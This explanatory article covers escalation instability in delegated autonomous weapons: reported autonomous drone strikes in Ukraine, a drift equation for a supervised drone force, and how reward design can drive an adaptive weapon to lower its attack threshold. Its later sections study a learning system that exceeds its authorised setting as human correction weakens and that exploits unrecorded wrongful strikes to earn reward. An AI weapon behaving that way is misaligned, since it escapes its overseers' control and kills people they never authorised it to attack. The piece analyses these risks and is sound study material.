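# Escalation instability in delegated autonomous weapons

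## Delegated weapons, adaptive policies and escalation

A delegated autonomous weapon selects and engages targets within limits people set beforehand, without a human decision on each strike. Commanders choose the area, the time window and the kinds of object it may attack, while software chooses the particular object and the moment. Escalation instability is a condition in which small increases in the use of force lead to further increases instead of dying away. Some writers argue that this could happen with a force of delegated weapons even if every weapon works properly and obeys its safety limits, provided that the software also changes its behaviour in response to results. The argument borrows from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines such as autopilots steady, and one mathematical version is called the Recursive Strike Problem.

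Military writers describe human control by where a person stands relative to the "loop", the sequence from spotting a target to firing at it. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after someone approves that particular strike. Pilots who fly explosive drones by video link are in the loop, even when they mark a vehicle on the screen and let the drone home in by itself. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless someone stops it. For example, a warship's close-in gun in automatic mode shoots at incoming missiles while an operator watches and can break off. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch, as with a drone that flies without a radio link and attacks whatever matches its target category. Delegated weapons are those that operate with a human on or out of the loop.

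A person on the loop has less control than the phrase suggests. According to an essay on escalation in The Forge, an Australian defence department website, automation moves people from active control to passive monitoring, where they are bad at catching rare errors and tend to trust the machine too much.

### Autonomous target selection in combat

The war in Ukraine has pushed weapons towards autonomy, largely because of jamming. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) cites an account that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because jamming cuts the radio signal or the target is out of radio range. A drone that can finish the attack alone avoids this problem, and most of the autonomy in use is limited to this final step. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* gives the example of Russia's Tyuvik drones, which strike by themselves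 after an operator has chosen the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise found that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

Two reported cases go further. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a test from two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode", with no link to an operator and no video feed. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The Ukrainians later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded from what they saw that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The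 deaths are therefore inferred from the aftermath, and the only source for the account is a drone maker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine officially forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. The test also may not have been the first of its kind. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had taken part in attacks on retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish that any of them had killed someone unguided.

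Physical evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian Molniya, a small winged attack drone, exploded near a gas station on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, lists what Ukrainian investigators found. The drone had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could read its stored terrain images and target-recognition code. They believe that operators sent the drone towards the gas station and that its software then looked for propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*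 (2026) adds that it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, so the people it killed were not the target its software had chosen.

Ruberry (2026) reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The account depends on Ukrainian officials and specialists, and the wreckage that Times reporters photographed came from other drones in the campaign. Still, missing antennas and readable code are much better evidence than a remark at a press event.

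Both cases sit awkwardly beside accounts on which nothing of the kind had happened. Dasdan writes that weapons able to identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target with no human action had not appeared by the end of 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached a similar verdict after more than a dozen interviews. Most of the conflict comes from dates and definitions:

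- The Euromaidan Press article came out before Kokhanovskyy spoke, when the 2024 test was still secret. Even so, one of its interviewees, a drone developer who uses the name Walrus, said that both sides had the capability and were not using it widely.
- Dasdan's description is demanding. Nobody has reported that the ten quadcopters ranked targets or told several kinds apart; by Kokhanovskyy's account they attacked whatever they found.
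- The Zaporizhzhia strike took place in 2026, after the period that Dasdan describes.

The two sets of reports are consistent if, by the end of 2025, no army in this war used such weapons routinely but one army had probably tried them once.

The pace has picked up since then. Meduza reports Ukrainian statements that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and that Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, describes a strike on Kyiv on 2 December by drones with autonomous guidance, and says that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reports that Ukrainian soldiers say people still make the decision to attack. But President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as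 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

### Policies and their adaptation

In machine learning, a policy is the rule, usually learned, that a system uses to turn what it observes into actions. The Molniya's policy was roughly to compare the ground with stored images, steer along a set course, look for shapes like propane tanks and dive at one.

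Policy adaptation is any change in that rule made in response to results, during or between missions. It is recursive when the changed policy produces the results that drive the next change. Definitions of autonomy often don't distinguish adaptation from target selection. The Forge essay, following the scholar Heather Roff, puts target selection, learning and adaptation together at the autonomous end of a single spectrum. An analysis of escalation has to treat them separately, because a weapon can choose its own targets by a rule that never changes.

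The two combat cases appear to show this. The Zaporizhzhia drone relied on earlier training, and nothing in the reports on the wreckage suggests that it learned in flight. It could hardly have passed on a lesson either, since it had no radio and destroyed itself. Near Bakhmut, people had to send other drones to find out what had happened. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, a commentary on both incidents written just before treaty talks in Geneva, says that machine-learning systems can adapt in real time, but describes this as a general property of the technology and gives no evidence of it in either incident.

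The closest example of adaptation in the reporting occurs between missions. Kryzhanivska cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin's view that Russia sent some 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight, within 48 hours, partly to calibrate their optical guidance. Luzghin also says that Russia gathers evidence of the damage from footage that civilians post. If he is right, results from one raid shape the software for the next. But he is inferring Russia's purpose, and better aim is not the same as greater readiness to fire. Neither this case nor the two combat cases show adaptation that amplifies itself.

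### Escalation, chosen and unchosen

Escalation is an increase in the intensity, scope or geographical reach of force. Strategists call an increase in intensity "vertical escalation" and a widening of the conflict "horizontal escalation". Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke, Cold War theorists whom The Forge draws on, held that wars stay limited because each side recognises certain lines, often unspoken, and that escalation happens when someone crosses one. On that view, a single strike across a border can escalate a war more than fifty strikes along an existing front.

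Escalation can also be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is deliberate when a government decides to raise the level of force, as Israel did in 2018 when it bombed the Syrian airbase from which an Iranian drone had entered Israeli airspace. It is inadvertent when someone acts on purpose but does not see that the other side will treat the act as crossing a line. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019, apparently expecting that the loss of an uncrewed aircraft would change little. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. Accidental escalation starts with an unintended event, such as a malfunction or a mistaken identification. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran's leaders treated the shooting as deliberate.

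The argument about delegated weapons mainly concerns inadvertent escalation. In the scenario, commanders deliberately field the force and let it learn, and the weapons do what they were designed to do, but the commanders do not see where the combined behaviour is heading. An accident may start the escalation, although the argument holds without one. After an accident, engineers can look for the broken part, but they will find none if the escalation came from weapons working as designed.

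### Twenty drones and one supervisor

An imaginary force makes these notions concrete. Twenty reusable strike drones patrol an area. A recognition model in each drone gives every object it sees a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the object matches an enemy vehicle, and the drone attacks when the score passes a threshold. Real systems produce scores of this sort. Merlin Hipp, who runs the German firm Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press images of Russian vehicles with a percentage over each one, up to 90 for some close vehicles and lower for distant ones. (A score of 90 means a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against reality.)

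All twenty drones share one threshold, which commanders have authorised at 90. After each day's flights the drones report their results, and a learning program uses the reports to adjust the threshold for the whole force. One supervisor watches all twenty and can reset the threshold to 90 or ground the drones, so she is on the loop. Such an arrangement is attractive because it saves manpower. Walrus told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let a single operator control strikes on several targets at once.

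Policy drift, written x, is how far the threshold has fallen below its authorised setting. If that setting is 90, x is 6 at a threshold of 84 and zero at 90. It is negative if the drones become more cautious than their commanders asked. Drift measures permissiveness, not strikes or deaths. A six-point drop may change nothing over an empty steppe but a great deal over a town full of delivery vans.

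Suppose that on the first day the drones attack eight objects and report seven hits. The program treats this as a sign that the threshold is wasting opportunities and lowers it to 88. The next day the drones attack ten objects and report nine hits, so the program lowers the threshold again. The extra hits may include a tractor, but a burning tractor looks much like a burning truck from the air, and the report records a hit either way. The lower threshold has therefore produced reports that lead the program to lower it further. If the reports had identified the tractor, the same program might have raised the threshold. Whether the drift reinforces itself depends on what the drones report and what the program rewards.

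Stability here means that a system returns towards its earlier state after a disturbance. Suppose one bad batch of reports pushes x up to 2. In a stable force, x falls back to 1, then to a half, and the episode ends. In an unstable one, x climbs to 3, then to 4.5, without any further bad reports. A stable force can still be very violent if its authorised setting is violent, and an unstable force can look calm until something disturbs it. Stability in this sense is separate from what strategists call "crisis stability", which means that neither side gains by striking first.

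### The argument in five premises

With the twenty drones in view, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Policies adapt.** Results change the rule by which the weapons act. In the example, the learning program moves the threshold after each day's reports.
2. **Adaptation can amplify itself.** A lower threshold brings more attacks, more attacks bring more reported hits, and the program lowers the threshold again.
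3. **Local limits do not guarantee joint stability.** Each drone checks that an object lies inside its assigned area and scores above the current threshold. All twenty drones can pass both checks every time while the threshold they share keeps falling.
4. **Supervision is late or intermittent.** One person cannot follow twenty drones continuously, links fail, and a correction takes time to arrive. Meanwhile the drones keep acting on the drifted setting.
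5. **Opponents react.** More strikes draw more fire and new deployments from the other side, and these become part of what the drones observe and learn from.

The conclusion is that escalation instability is structurally possible. A force built this way could move further and further from its authorised behaviour without a malfunction and without anyone deciding to escalate. It does not follow that this is likely, or that any existing force has the defect.

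Within the force, the argument depends mostly on self-amplification. Without it, late supervision would leave an error uncorrected for longer, but the error would not grow by itself. Opponents' reactions could create a feedback loop between two forces even if neither side's software learned anything. Small Wars Journal warns of such a loop as a battlefield "flash crash", a term for sudden market plunges in which trading programs react to one another faster than people can intervene. Reactions can also reduce escalation. In war games by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, which The Forge reports, the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. The fifth premise therefore holds only if opponents react in a way that adds to the drift.

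## The stability condition: amplification against corrective authority

Whether the twenty drones' shared threshold drifts without limit or comes back depends on how fast the learning program turns existing drift into more drift and how fast supervision removes it. Deusdedit Ruhangariyo treats this as a question in control theory, the Recursive Strike Problem. Ruhangariyo asks when "recursive policy reinforcement in delegated lethal architectures remains mean-square bounded", meaning when a force that keeps learning from its own strikes will hold its average squared drift below some fixed level, however long it operates.

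The paper defines the Effective Policy Restraint (EPR) ratio, a unitless measure of how far corrective authority dominates recursive amplification. Given some assumptions about the system, enough dominance guarantees boundedness. Ruhangariyo argues that escalation instability becomes structurally possible where amplification exceeds correction. This account rests on the paper's abstract, which describes the ratio in words and gives no formula. The equations below are textbook mathematics for the simplest system of this kind, and the paper's own equations may be quite different.

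### One equation for drift

In the earlier example the learning program moved the threshold once a day. Suppose instead that the drones report throughout the day and the program makes a small adjustment every few minutes. Drift then changes almost continuously, and the simplest equation for it is

dx = (a − c)x dt + s dW

The left side is the small change in drift over a short time dt. The symbols on the right are:

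- **x**, the policy drift, in points.
- **a**, the recursive amplification, per hour. If a is 0.5, a drift of 2 points produces further drift at 1 point per hour.
- **c**, the corrective authority, per hour. If c is 1.0, supervision pulls a drift of 2 points back at 2 points per hour.
- **dW**, the random part. W is a Brownian motion, a path that wanders with no preferred direction. Its change over any interval follows a bell curve with mean zero and a variance equal to the length of the interval.
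- **s**, the strength of the random shocks, such as a dirty lens or a batch of mistaken reports. If s² is 0.04, an hour of luck alone typically moves the threshold by 0.2 points.

Without the last term, drift would grow or shrink exponentially, depending on whether a or c is larger. The last term never goes away, because mistaken reports keep moving the threshold even when it is exactly 90. Mateos-Núñez and Cortés (2015), in *pth moment noise-to-state stability of stochastic differential equations with persistent noise*, explain that such noise generally rules out the usual notion of stability, in which a system comes to rest at its target. They use a weaker notion, ultimate boundedness, in which the system ends up within some distance of the target, and that distance depends on the strength of the noise.

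*Stochastic averaging principle and stability for multi-valued McKean-Vlasov stochastic differential equations* (2023) formally defines the mean-square version of the stability condition. The average squared state must always lie below a constant plus an exponentially shrinking multiple of its starting value. The force may begin with a large drift, but the effect of that drift must fade and leave only a fixed amount sustained by the noise.

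The definition uses squared drift because positive and negative drifts cancel in a plain average, which can make an unstable force look stable. If half of a thousand simulated runs of the same campaign, with the same drones but different chance events, end with the threshold 5 points too low and the other half end with it 5 points too high, the average drift is zero but the average squared drift is 25. In the equation above, a force that starts with zero drift has an average drift of zero forever, even when a is much larger than c.

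### Deriving the condition

Engineers usually prove results like this with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from where it should be. It works like the height of a marble in a bowl, which is zero at the bottom and positive everywhere else. If the height falls along every possible path, the marble must end up at the bottom, and we can know this without working out its path. This is useful here because most equations with noise in them have no explicit solution. For the drones, the obvious Lyapunov function is x².

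Ordinary calculus gives the wrong rate of change for x², because it ignores a contribution from the noise. Itô's formula, the version of the chain rule for random processes, supplies it. To see where it comes from, take a short step of h hours. The equation moves x by (a − c)xh plus a shock of s√h·Z, where Z is a random number from a bell curve with average 0 and average square 1. Squaring the new x gives the old x² plus these terms:

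- 2(a − c)x²h, the effect of amplification and correction;
- 2xs√h·Z, which averages out to zero over many runs, because good and bad luck cancel;
- s²h·Z², which averages s²h, because squares are never negative and so cannot cancel;
- leftovers that become negligible as the step gets shorter.

Write M for the average of x² over all the runs. Dividing by h and letting the step shrink gives

dM/dt = 2(a − c)M + s²

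The s² is what Itô's formula adds. Shocks in both directions raise the squared drift on average, so noise feeds M at a constant rate whatever the threshold is doing. If c exceeds a, correction removes squared drift in proportion to M, and the two effects balance at

M = s² / (2(c − a))

If a exceeds c, both terms increase M, and it grows without limit. If a equals c, M still grows without limit, but only by s² per hour.

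*On the practical global uniform asymptotic stability of stochastic differential equations* (2015) has the same calculation in different notation. The example has one threshold, but a real policy may have millions of adjustable numbers. *Stochastic Boundedness of State Trajectories of Stable LTI Systems* (2017) covers the linear case with several variables, where a weighted sum of squares and products replaces x² and Itô's formula again adds a constant. Kim and Sreenath's *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) has a general result that doesn't need linearity. If a Lyapunov function decays on average at some rate while noise adds a constant amount, its average settles at or below the constant divided by the rate. A decay rate of 2(c − a) and a constant of s² give the formula above.

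### With numbers

Let a be 0.5 per hour, c 1.0 per hour and s² 0.04. The mean square M settles at 0.04 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.04. The typical drift is the square root of this, 0.2, so the threshold usually stays within a few tenths of a point of 90. If a bad batch of reports pushes the drift to 2 points, M jumps to 4. It falls to about 1.5 after an hour and 0.11 after four, and is back to about 0.04 by the end of a working day.

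If c falls to 0.4, perhaps because the supervisor has taken on another group of drones, amplification exceeds correction by 0.1 per hour, and M eventually doubles about every three and a half hours. The typical drift is 1.3 points after ten hours and 5.4 after a day. After two days the formula gives 60 points, which is absurd because the scores stop at 100 and the threshold cannot rise more than 10 points above 90. The linear equation is a guide to how a small drift begins to grow, but it predicts the final size of a large drift poorly.

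Restoring c to 1.0 after the first day brings the mean square back below 0.1 in a little over six hours. The threshold recovers quickly, but the strikes the drones made in the meantime are permanent, and the equation does not include them.

The condition holds for values of c just above a, but the results there are still poor. The table keeps a at 0.5 and s² at 0.04. Its last column gives the time the excess in M takes to shrink to 37% of its initial size after a disturbance.

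| c per hour | M settles at | Typical drift, points | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 hour |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 5 hours |
| 0.51 | 2 | 1.4 | 50 hours |
| 0.501 | 20 | 4.5 | 500 hours |
| 0.5 | no limit | keeps growing | none |
| 0.4 | no limit | keeps growing | none |

A force with c at 0.501 passes the stability test, but its typical drift is more than twenty times that of the force with c at 1.0, and the effects of a single bad day take weeks to wear off.

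The natural measure of dominance in this equation is c/a, which has no units because both rates are per hour. It is 2 in the first example and 0.8 after the cut. The EPR ratio may reduce to c/a in the linear case, but this is a guess. If it does, commanders cannot use it alone to predict how much drift to expect. A force with a at 0.05 and c at 0.1 also has a ratio of 2, yet its mean square settles at 0.4, ten times as high as in the first example. The ratio determines whether the mean square has a ceiling, but the height of that ceiling depends on the difference between the rates and on the noise.

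An obvious response is to make c very large, which would in effect fix the drones' threshold at 90. The commanders would then lose whatever they hoped to gain from letting the force learn. Kim and Sreenath study a related choice, in which a controller is penalised for moving a system differently from some reference behaviour, such as that of a baseline controller. A heavier penalty keeps the system closer to the reference but generally worsens performance on the task. Presumably anyone who fields an adaptive weapon wants some adaptation, so there will be pressure to keep c modest.

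### What the assumptions do

In practice, amplification is unlikely to be a fixed multiple of drift. Ruhangariyo's analysis allows for nonlinear relationships, subject to sector bounds, linear growth conditions and uniformly bounded diffusion, which are all standard assumptions in control theory.

A **sector bound** confines a curve between two straight lines through the origin. Suppose that amplification always lies between 0.2 and 0.5 times the current drift, and correction between 0.7 and 1.0 times. An analyst can then apply the linear formula without knowing the exact curves, by assuming the worst combination, amplification at 0.5 and correction at 0.7, at every level of drift. This gives a long-run mean square of no more than 0.1.

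**Linear growth** means that the forces acting on the drift increase no faster than in proportion to its size. This condition prevents the drift from becoming infinite in a finite time. If amplification were proportional to the square of the drift, so that a drift of 1 point grew at 1 point per hour and a drift of 10 points at 100 points per hour, an uncorrected drift of 1 point would reach infinity after exactly one hour. Mateos-Núñez and Cortés use a looser condition that limits growth away from the target but not the pull towards it. Together with a smoothness requirement, this looser condition guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution for all time.

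**Uniformly bounded diffusion** means that the strength of the noise stays below a fixed limit at every level of drift. This may be the hardest of the three to accept for a weapon. As the threshold falls, the drones attack more doubtful objects, and the reports on them are probably less reliable. Suppose the shocks grow in proportion to the drift, with strength kx instead of s. The mean square then follows dM/dt = (2(a − c) + k²)M. With a = 0.5, c = 1.0 and k² = 1.2, M grows at a rate of 0.2 per hour and doubles about every three and a half hours, even though correction is twice as strong as amplification.

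In that last example, drift shrinks towards zero in almost every run, but a few runs with enormous drift dominate the average. A mean-square criterion is therefore sensitive to rare disasters. This is sensible in a test for weapons, but "unstable in mean square" does not always describe how a typical force would behave.

### Failing a sufficient condition

A sufficient condition guarantees a result when it holds, but the result may still occur when it fails. Being born in Paris, for example, is sufficient for being born in France but not necessary, since people born in Lyon were also born in France. For the linear equation, c greater than a is both sufficient and necessary, because M grows without limit whenever the condition fails. For nonlinear systems, such a condition is usually sufficient but not necessary.

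One reason a stable system can fail the test is that sector bounds rely on worst-case reasoning. Suppose the supervisor barely notices drift below 1 point, so correction there is only 0.4 times the drift, while amplification is 0.3 times. Above 1 point, amplification rises to 0.5 times the drift and correction to 1.0 times. Correction exceeds amplification at every level of drift, but the system still fails the test because the test compares the strongest amplification at any level, 0.5, with the weakest correction at any level, 0.4.

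Another way is for amplification to run out. At some point the area contains no more objects that look even slightly like vehicles, and a lower threshold brings no more reported hits. A standard way to model such saturation is to add a term −x³, which is negligible for small drift and overwhelming for large drift:

dx = (a − c)x dt − x³ dt + s dW

With a at 0.5 and c at 0.4, a small drift still grows, because the cube of a small number is tiny. Growth stops where (a − c)x equals x³, at x = √(a − c), or about 0.32 points. A matching point lies at −0.32, on the cautious side. When noise is small, the drift stays near one of these two points for long periods. At s² = 0.04, the noise is large enough that the drift wanders back and forth between them, but it remains bounded. Itô's formula now gives dM/dt = 0.2M − 2E[x⁴] + 0.04, where E[x⁴] is the average fourth power of the drift. That average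 is never less than M², so M ends up at or below 0.2.

The cubic term also violates the usual form of the linear growth condition, since x³ grows faster than any linear function. The system does satisfy the looser condition of Mateos-Núñez and Cortés, because the cubic term pulls inward. So a system can violate both the inequality and an assumption and still be well behaved. Even when a system meets every assumption, the test may fail only because x² was a bad choice of Lyapunov function and another would have worked.

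This affects how much the sentence about structural possibility can support. If amplification exceeds correction, the guarantee no longer holds, and whether the force escalates depends on details that the inequality leaves out. Ruhangariyo appears to accept this. The paper reports simulations of three nonlinear families of systems that show transitions between bounded and unbounded behaviour, and it distinguishes "analytical sufficiency" from what particular models do. The abstract does not identify the three families or give the parameter values at which the transitions occurred. Simulated systems that stay bounded below the theoretical threshold would be consistent with the theorem and would show how conservative its condition is.

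Simulations near a transition are also hard to interpret. In the linear equation with a at 0.5 and a starting drift of zero, the mean square after 100 hours is about 3.6 if c is 0.501 and about 4.4 if c is 0.499. It eventually levels off in the first case and grows without limit in the second, but over the first 100 hours the two curves rise in much the same way.

An experiment can refute the application of the theorem to a particular weapon but not the theorem itself, although the abstract calls the ratio a "falsifiable structural invariant". If a force with a good ratio escalated, that would count against the claim that the force met the theorem's assumptions. For the reasons above, a force with a poor ratio that did not escalate would not falsify the invariant.

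### Bounded drift and safe drift

Boundedness guarantees only that the drift has a ceiling, which may be far too high. If the saturating term in the last equation weakens from x³ to 0.001x³ and everything else stays the same, the drift settles about 10 points above or below the authorised threshold. On the permissive side, the drones operate indefinitely with a threshold of about 80, although their commanders authorised 90. The force is mean-square bounded, but it is not stable, because it will not return to the authorised threshold by itself.

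On a scoring scale from 0 to 100, a threshold with an authorised setting of 90 can never drift by more than 90 points, so its mean square drift can never exceed 8,100. Any policy whose settings have a finite range is trivially bounded in this way, even that of a drone that fires at everything. Commanders therefore need to know whether the bound is below the level they can accept, and they have to set that level on grounds outside the mathematics.

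A system that behaves well on average can still occasionally behave badly. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) studies controllers that use a neural network to learn about the machine they are steering. The network's accuracy is guaranteed only while the system stays inside a certain region, and with persistent noise there is always some probability that the system will leave that region, even if it starts well inside. The paper calculates that probability from the starting point and the ultimate bound, and criticises earlier studies for leaving the risk out.

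For the drones, the mean square settles at 2 when c is 0.51. Suppose commanders can tolerate a threshold no lower than 87. Under the linear equation, the threshold is below 87 about 1.7% of the time in the long run, an average of about twelve hours per thirty-day month. Because this system recovers so slowly, those hours would come in long stretches separated by quiet months. The drift eventually crosses any level, although in a well-corrected force a large excursion may take longer to occur than any war lasts.

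Squaring the drift also removes its direction. In the linear equation, a force that starts at zero with *a* greater than *c* is as likely to become too cautious as too permissive. A force whose threshold has climbed to 100 attacks almost nothing, which is a military failure but the opposite of escalation. To conclude that unstable drift produces escalation, we must also assume that the learning program pushes harder towards firing than away from it. The reported hits in the earlier example support this assumption, because a strike that never happened produces no report.

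The calculation does not assess lawfulness, since drift can be zero even when the authorised setting is itself indiscriminate. Ruhangariyo states that the result does not address "ethical alignment, legal compliance, or strategic doctrine".

### What the equation leaves out

In the equation, correction acts on the current drift. A supervisor working from an hour-old report corrects a drift that has since changed, so strong correction can overshoot. With this delay, comparing c with a is no longer enough to determine stability. *Second Moment Boundedness of Linear Stochastic Delay Differential Equations* (2012) relates the growth or decay of such a system to the roots of an equation that includes the delay.

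The equation also has no term for an opponent, so enemy action can enter only as noise, which by definition does not respond to what the drones do. An enemy whose reactions added to the drift would raise a, and might raise it further as the fighting went on. Using a single x also treats the whole force as sharing one threshold and leaves out how separate units influence one another.

Finally, the equation takes a and c as given, but an engineer who watches the threshold under normal supervision can estimate only the difference between them, because that difference governs the drift. The same record fits a force with a at 0.5 and c at 1.0, or one with a at 5.0 and c at 5.5. If supervision weakened by a fifth, the first force would remain stable, since its c would fall to 0.8 and still exceed a. The second force's c would fall to 4.4, below a, and its drift would begin to double in a little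 over an hour. To estimate the two rates separately, someone has to vary the supervision and observe how the drones respond.

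## How the policies of autonomous weapons adapt

The drift equation represents amplification as a single number. In a real weapon, amplification would come from a particular way of learning, which determines how quickly drift can build up and whether anyone reviews a change before it takes effect. A weapon's behaviour can change in three ways: the weapon can learn on board during a mission, engineers can retrain it between missions, or it can replan while its parameters (the numbers set in training) stay fixed.

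| | What changes | Time scale | Who approves the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board learning | Parameters, in flight | Fractions of a second to hours | Nobody approves each change; people approve the learning rule before launch |
| Retraining | Parameters, on the ground | Overnight to months | Engineers and whoever releases the new version |
| Replanning | Only the plan | Milliseconds to minutes | Nobody approves each plan; people approve the fixed policy before launch |

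A weapon can replan without changing its policy, because the policy already maps each situation to an action. Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, trained a neural network to divide a salvo of simulated missiles among moving targets. The missiles can detect the targets only during the last 8 to 16 seconds of flight, and the network takes a few milliseconds to produce an assignment. If the defenders shot down a missile bound for a valuable target, the network could divert another to replace it without any change to its parameters.

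A policy with fixed parameters can still drift if it has a memory. Suppose each drone counts its hits and uses a fixed formula to lower its threshold for attacking as the count rises. Each hit then makes later attacks more likely. For escalation, whether past results influence future attacks matters more than whether the parameters are fixed.

Public reporting from 2025 and 2026 contains no confirmed case of a strike weapon that changed its own parameters in flight. This is unsurprising because training a network takes far more computing power than running one. The Institute for the Study of War found that, as of early June 2025, neither Russia nor Ukraine had even used drones powered by AI or machine learning at scale.

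### Retraining in practice

The evidence for retraining between missions is much better. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested air-combat software on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Engineers had trained the software largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. DefenseScoop (2024) reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the software daily, updated the flight control laws overnight and reprogrammed the aircraft to fly the next morning. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. By the end, the X-62A was flying mock dogfights within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16, with two pilots aboard for safety.

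The tests show that engineers can retrain a combat policy between one day's flight and the next, but not how an air force would approve such changes in service. Breaking Defense reported a concern from James Valpiani, the commandant of the test pilot school, that no pathway exists to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

During the war, Ukrainian engineers have taken publicly available recognition models and trained them further on combat footage. Halldale, a publisher on military training, reports that they prefer small specialised models, which run on cheap chips and are quick to update. Quick updates matter because, according to CSIS, recognition models need continuous real-world data to stay accurate as opponents get better at hiding.

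The supply of data is growing. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry opened a training platform to outside partners. Its constantly updated data includes millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to RBC-Ukraine. By September the collection held more than 5 million frames (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*), and Britain was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it. The ministry controls access and delays the data's release to protect soldiers still in the field. The delay also slows any feedback loop through foreign companies.

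CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) adds that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. But much of this improvement comes from no longer needing a radio link in the final approach, so the figures do not isolate the effect of retraining. They also count only successes against intended targets, so they are little help in estimating how often the drones hit something they shouldn't have.

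Training on annotated frames also differs from the learning program that adjusts the threshold of the twenty drones. An annotator who labels a tractor as a tractor makes the model less likely to mistake the next one for a truck, regardless of the strike report. Drift can amplify itself only if the results of strikes influence the labels, the choice of footage or the threshold. No public account of the Ukrainian platform establishes whether strike results influence any of these.

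### How reinforcement can favour force

Suppose the learning program for the twenty drones earns 1 point for each reported hit and loses 9 points for each strike found to be wrongful. If an object has probability p of being an enemy vehicle, attacking it earns an average of p − 9(1 − p) points, which is positive when p is above 0.9. So if the drones' scores are accurate probabilities, the program will settle on the authorised threshold of 90 by itself.

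This works only if the program's record identifies every wrongful strike. Suppose it identifies a fraction r and counts the rest as hits, like the burning tractor in the earlier example. A wrongful strike then earns (1 − r) − 9r = 1 − 10r points on average, and the probability of a valid target above which an attack gains points on average falls to 1 − 1/(10r).

| Share of wrongful strikes the program learns of | Threshold it learns |
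|---|---|
| All | 90 |
| Half | 80 |
| A third | 70 |
| A tenth | 0 |

In the last row, the program gains from attacking anything with any chance of being a vehicle, even though the designers set the same penalty in every row. Late signals have a similar effect until they arrive. If investigators need a month to establish that a strike killed farmers, about thirty daily updates will have counted the strike as a success.

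If r, the share of strikes that analysts check, stays at a half, the program lowers the attack threshold to 80 and stops there. The error grows if a lower threshold reduces r. Suppose analysts can check ten strikes a day, which is normally all of them. On one busy day the drones attack twenty objects, so r falls to a half and the program lowers the threshold to 80. At 80 the drones find thirty objects to attack, so r falls to a third and the threshold drops to 70. Each drop leaves more strikes unchecked. More analysts would stop this, and so would a rule that unchecked strikes earn no points, because the program would then learn only from strikes with known outcomes.

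Actual reward designs can leave out the penalty. Gaudet and colleagues set the objective as the total value of destroyed targets. Every simulated target is worth at least 1 point, and the benchmark calculation they compare the network with must assign each missile to a target. The simulated sensor gets a target's value wrong one time in ten, but it never identifies a bystander as a target. These simplifications are reasonable in a study of how to divide up missiles, but they leave nothing in the simulation from which a policy could learn to hold fire.

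Strikes also change how the opponent behaves, which changes the next batch of training data. The footage that Ukraine shares includes soldiers jumping and drivers swerving to avoid drones, according to the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. A model trained on it could learn that a swerving vehicle is probably a target, but civilian drivers also swerve when a drone dives at them. Similarly, if the opponent moves its supplies from army trucks to delivery vans because the trucks keep getting hit, the next set of confirmed hits will contain more vans, and a model trained on that set may score every van in the area higher. But if the opponent puts out decoys and analysts recognise that strikes on them were wasted, retraining should make the drones more selective.

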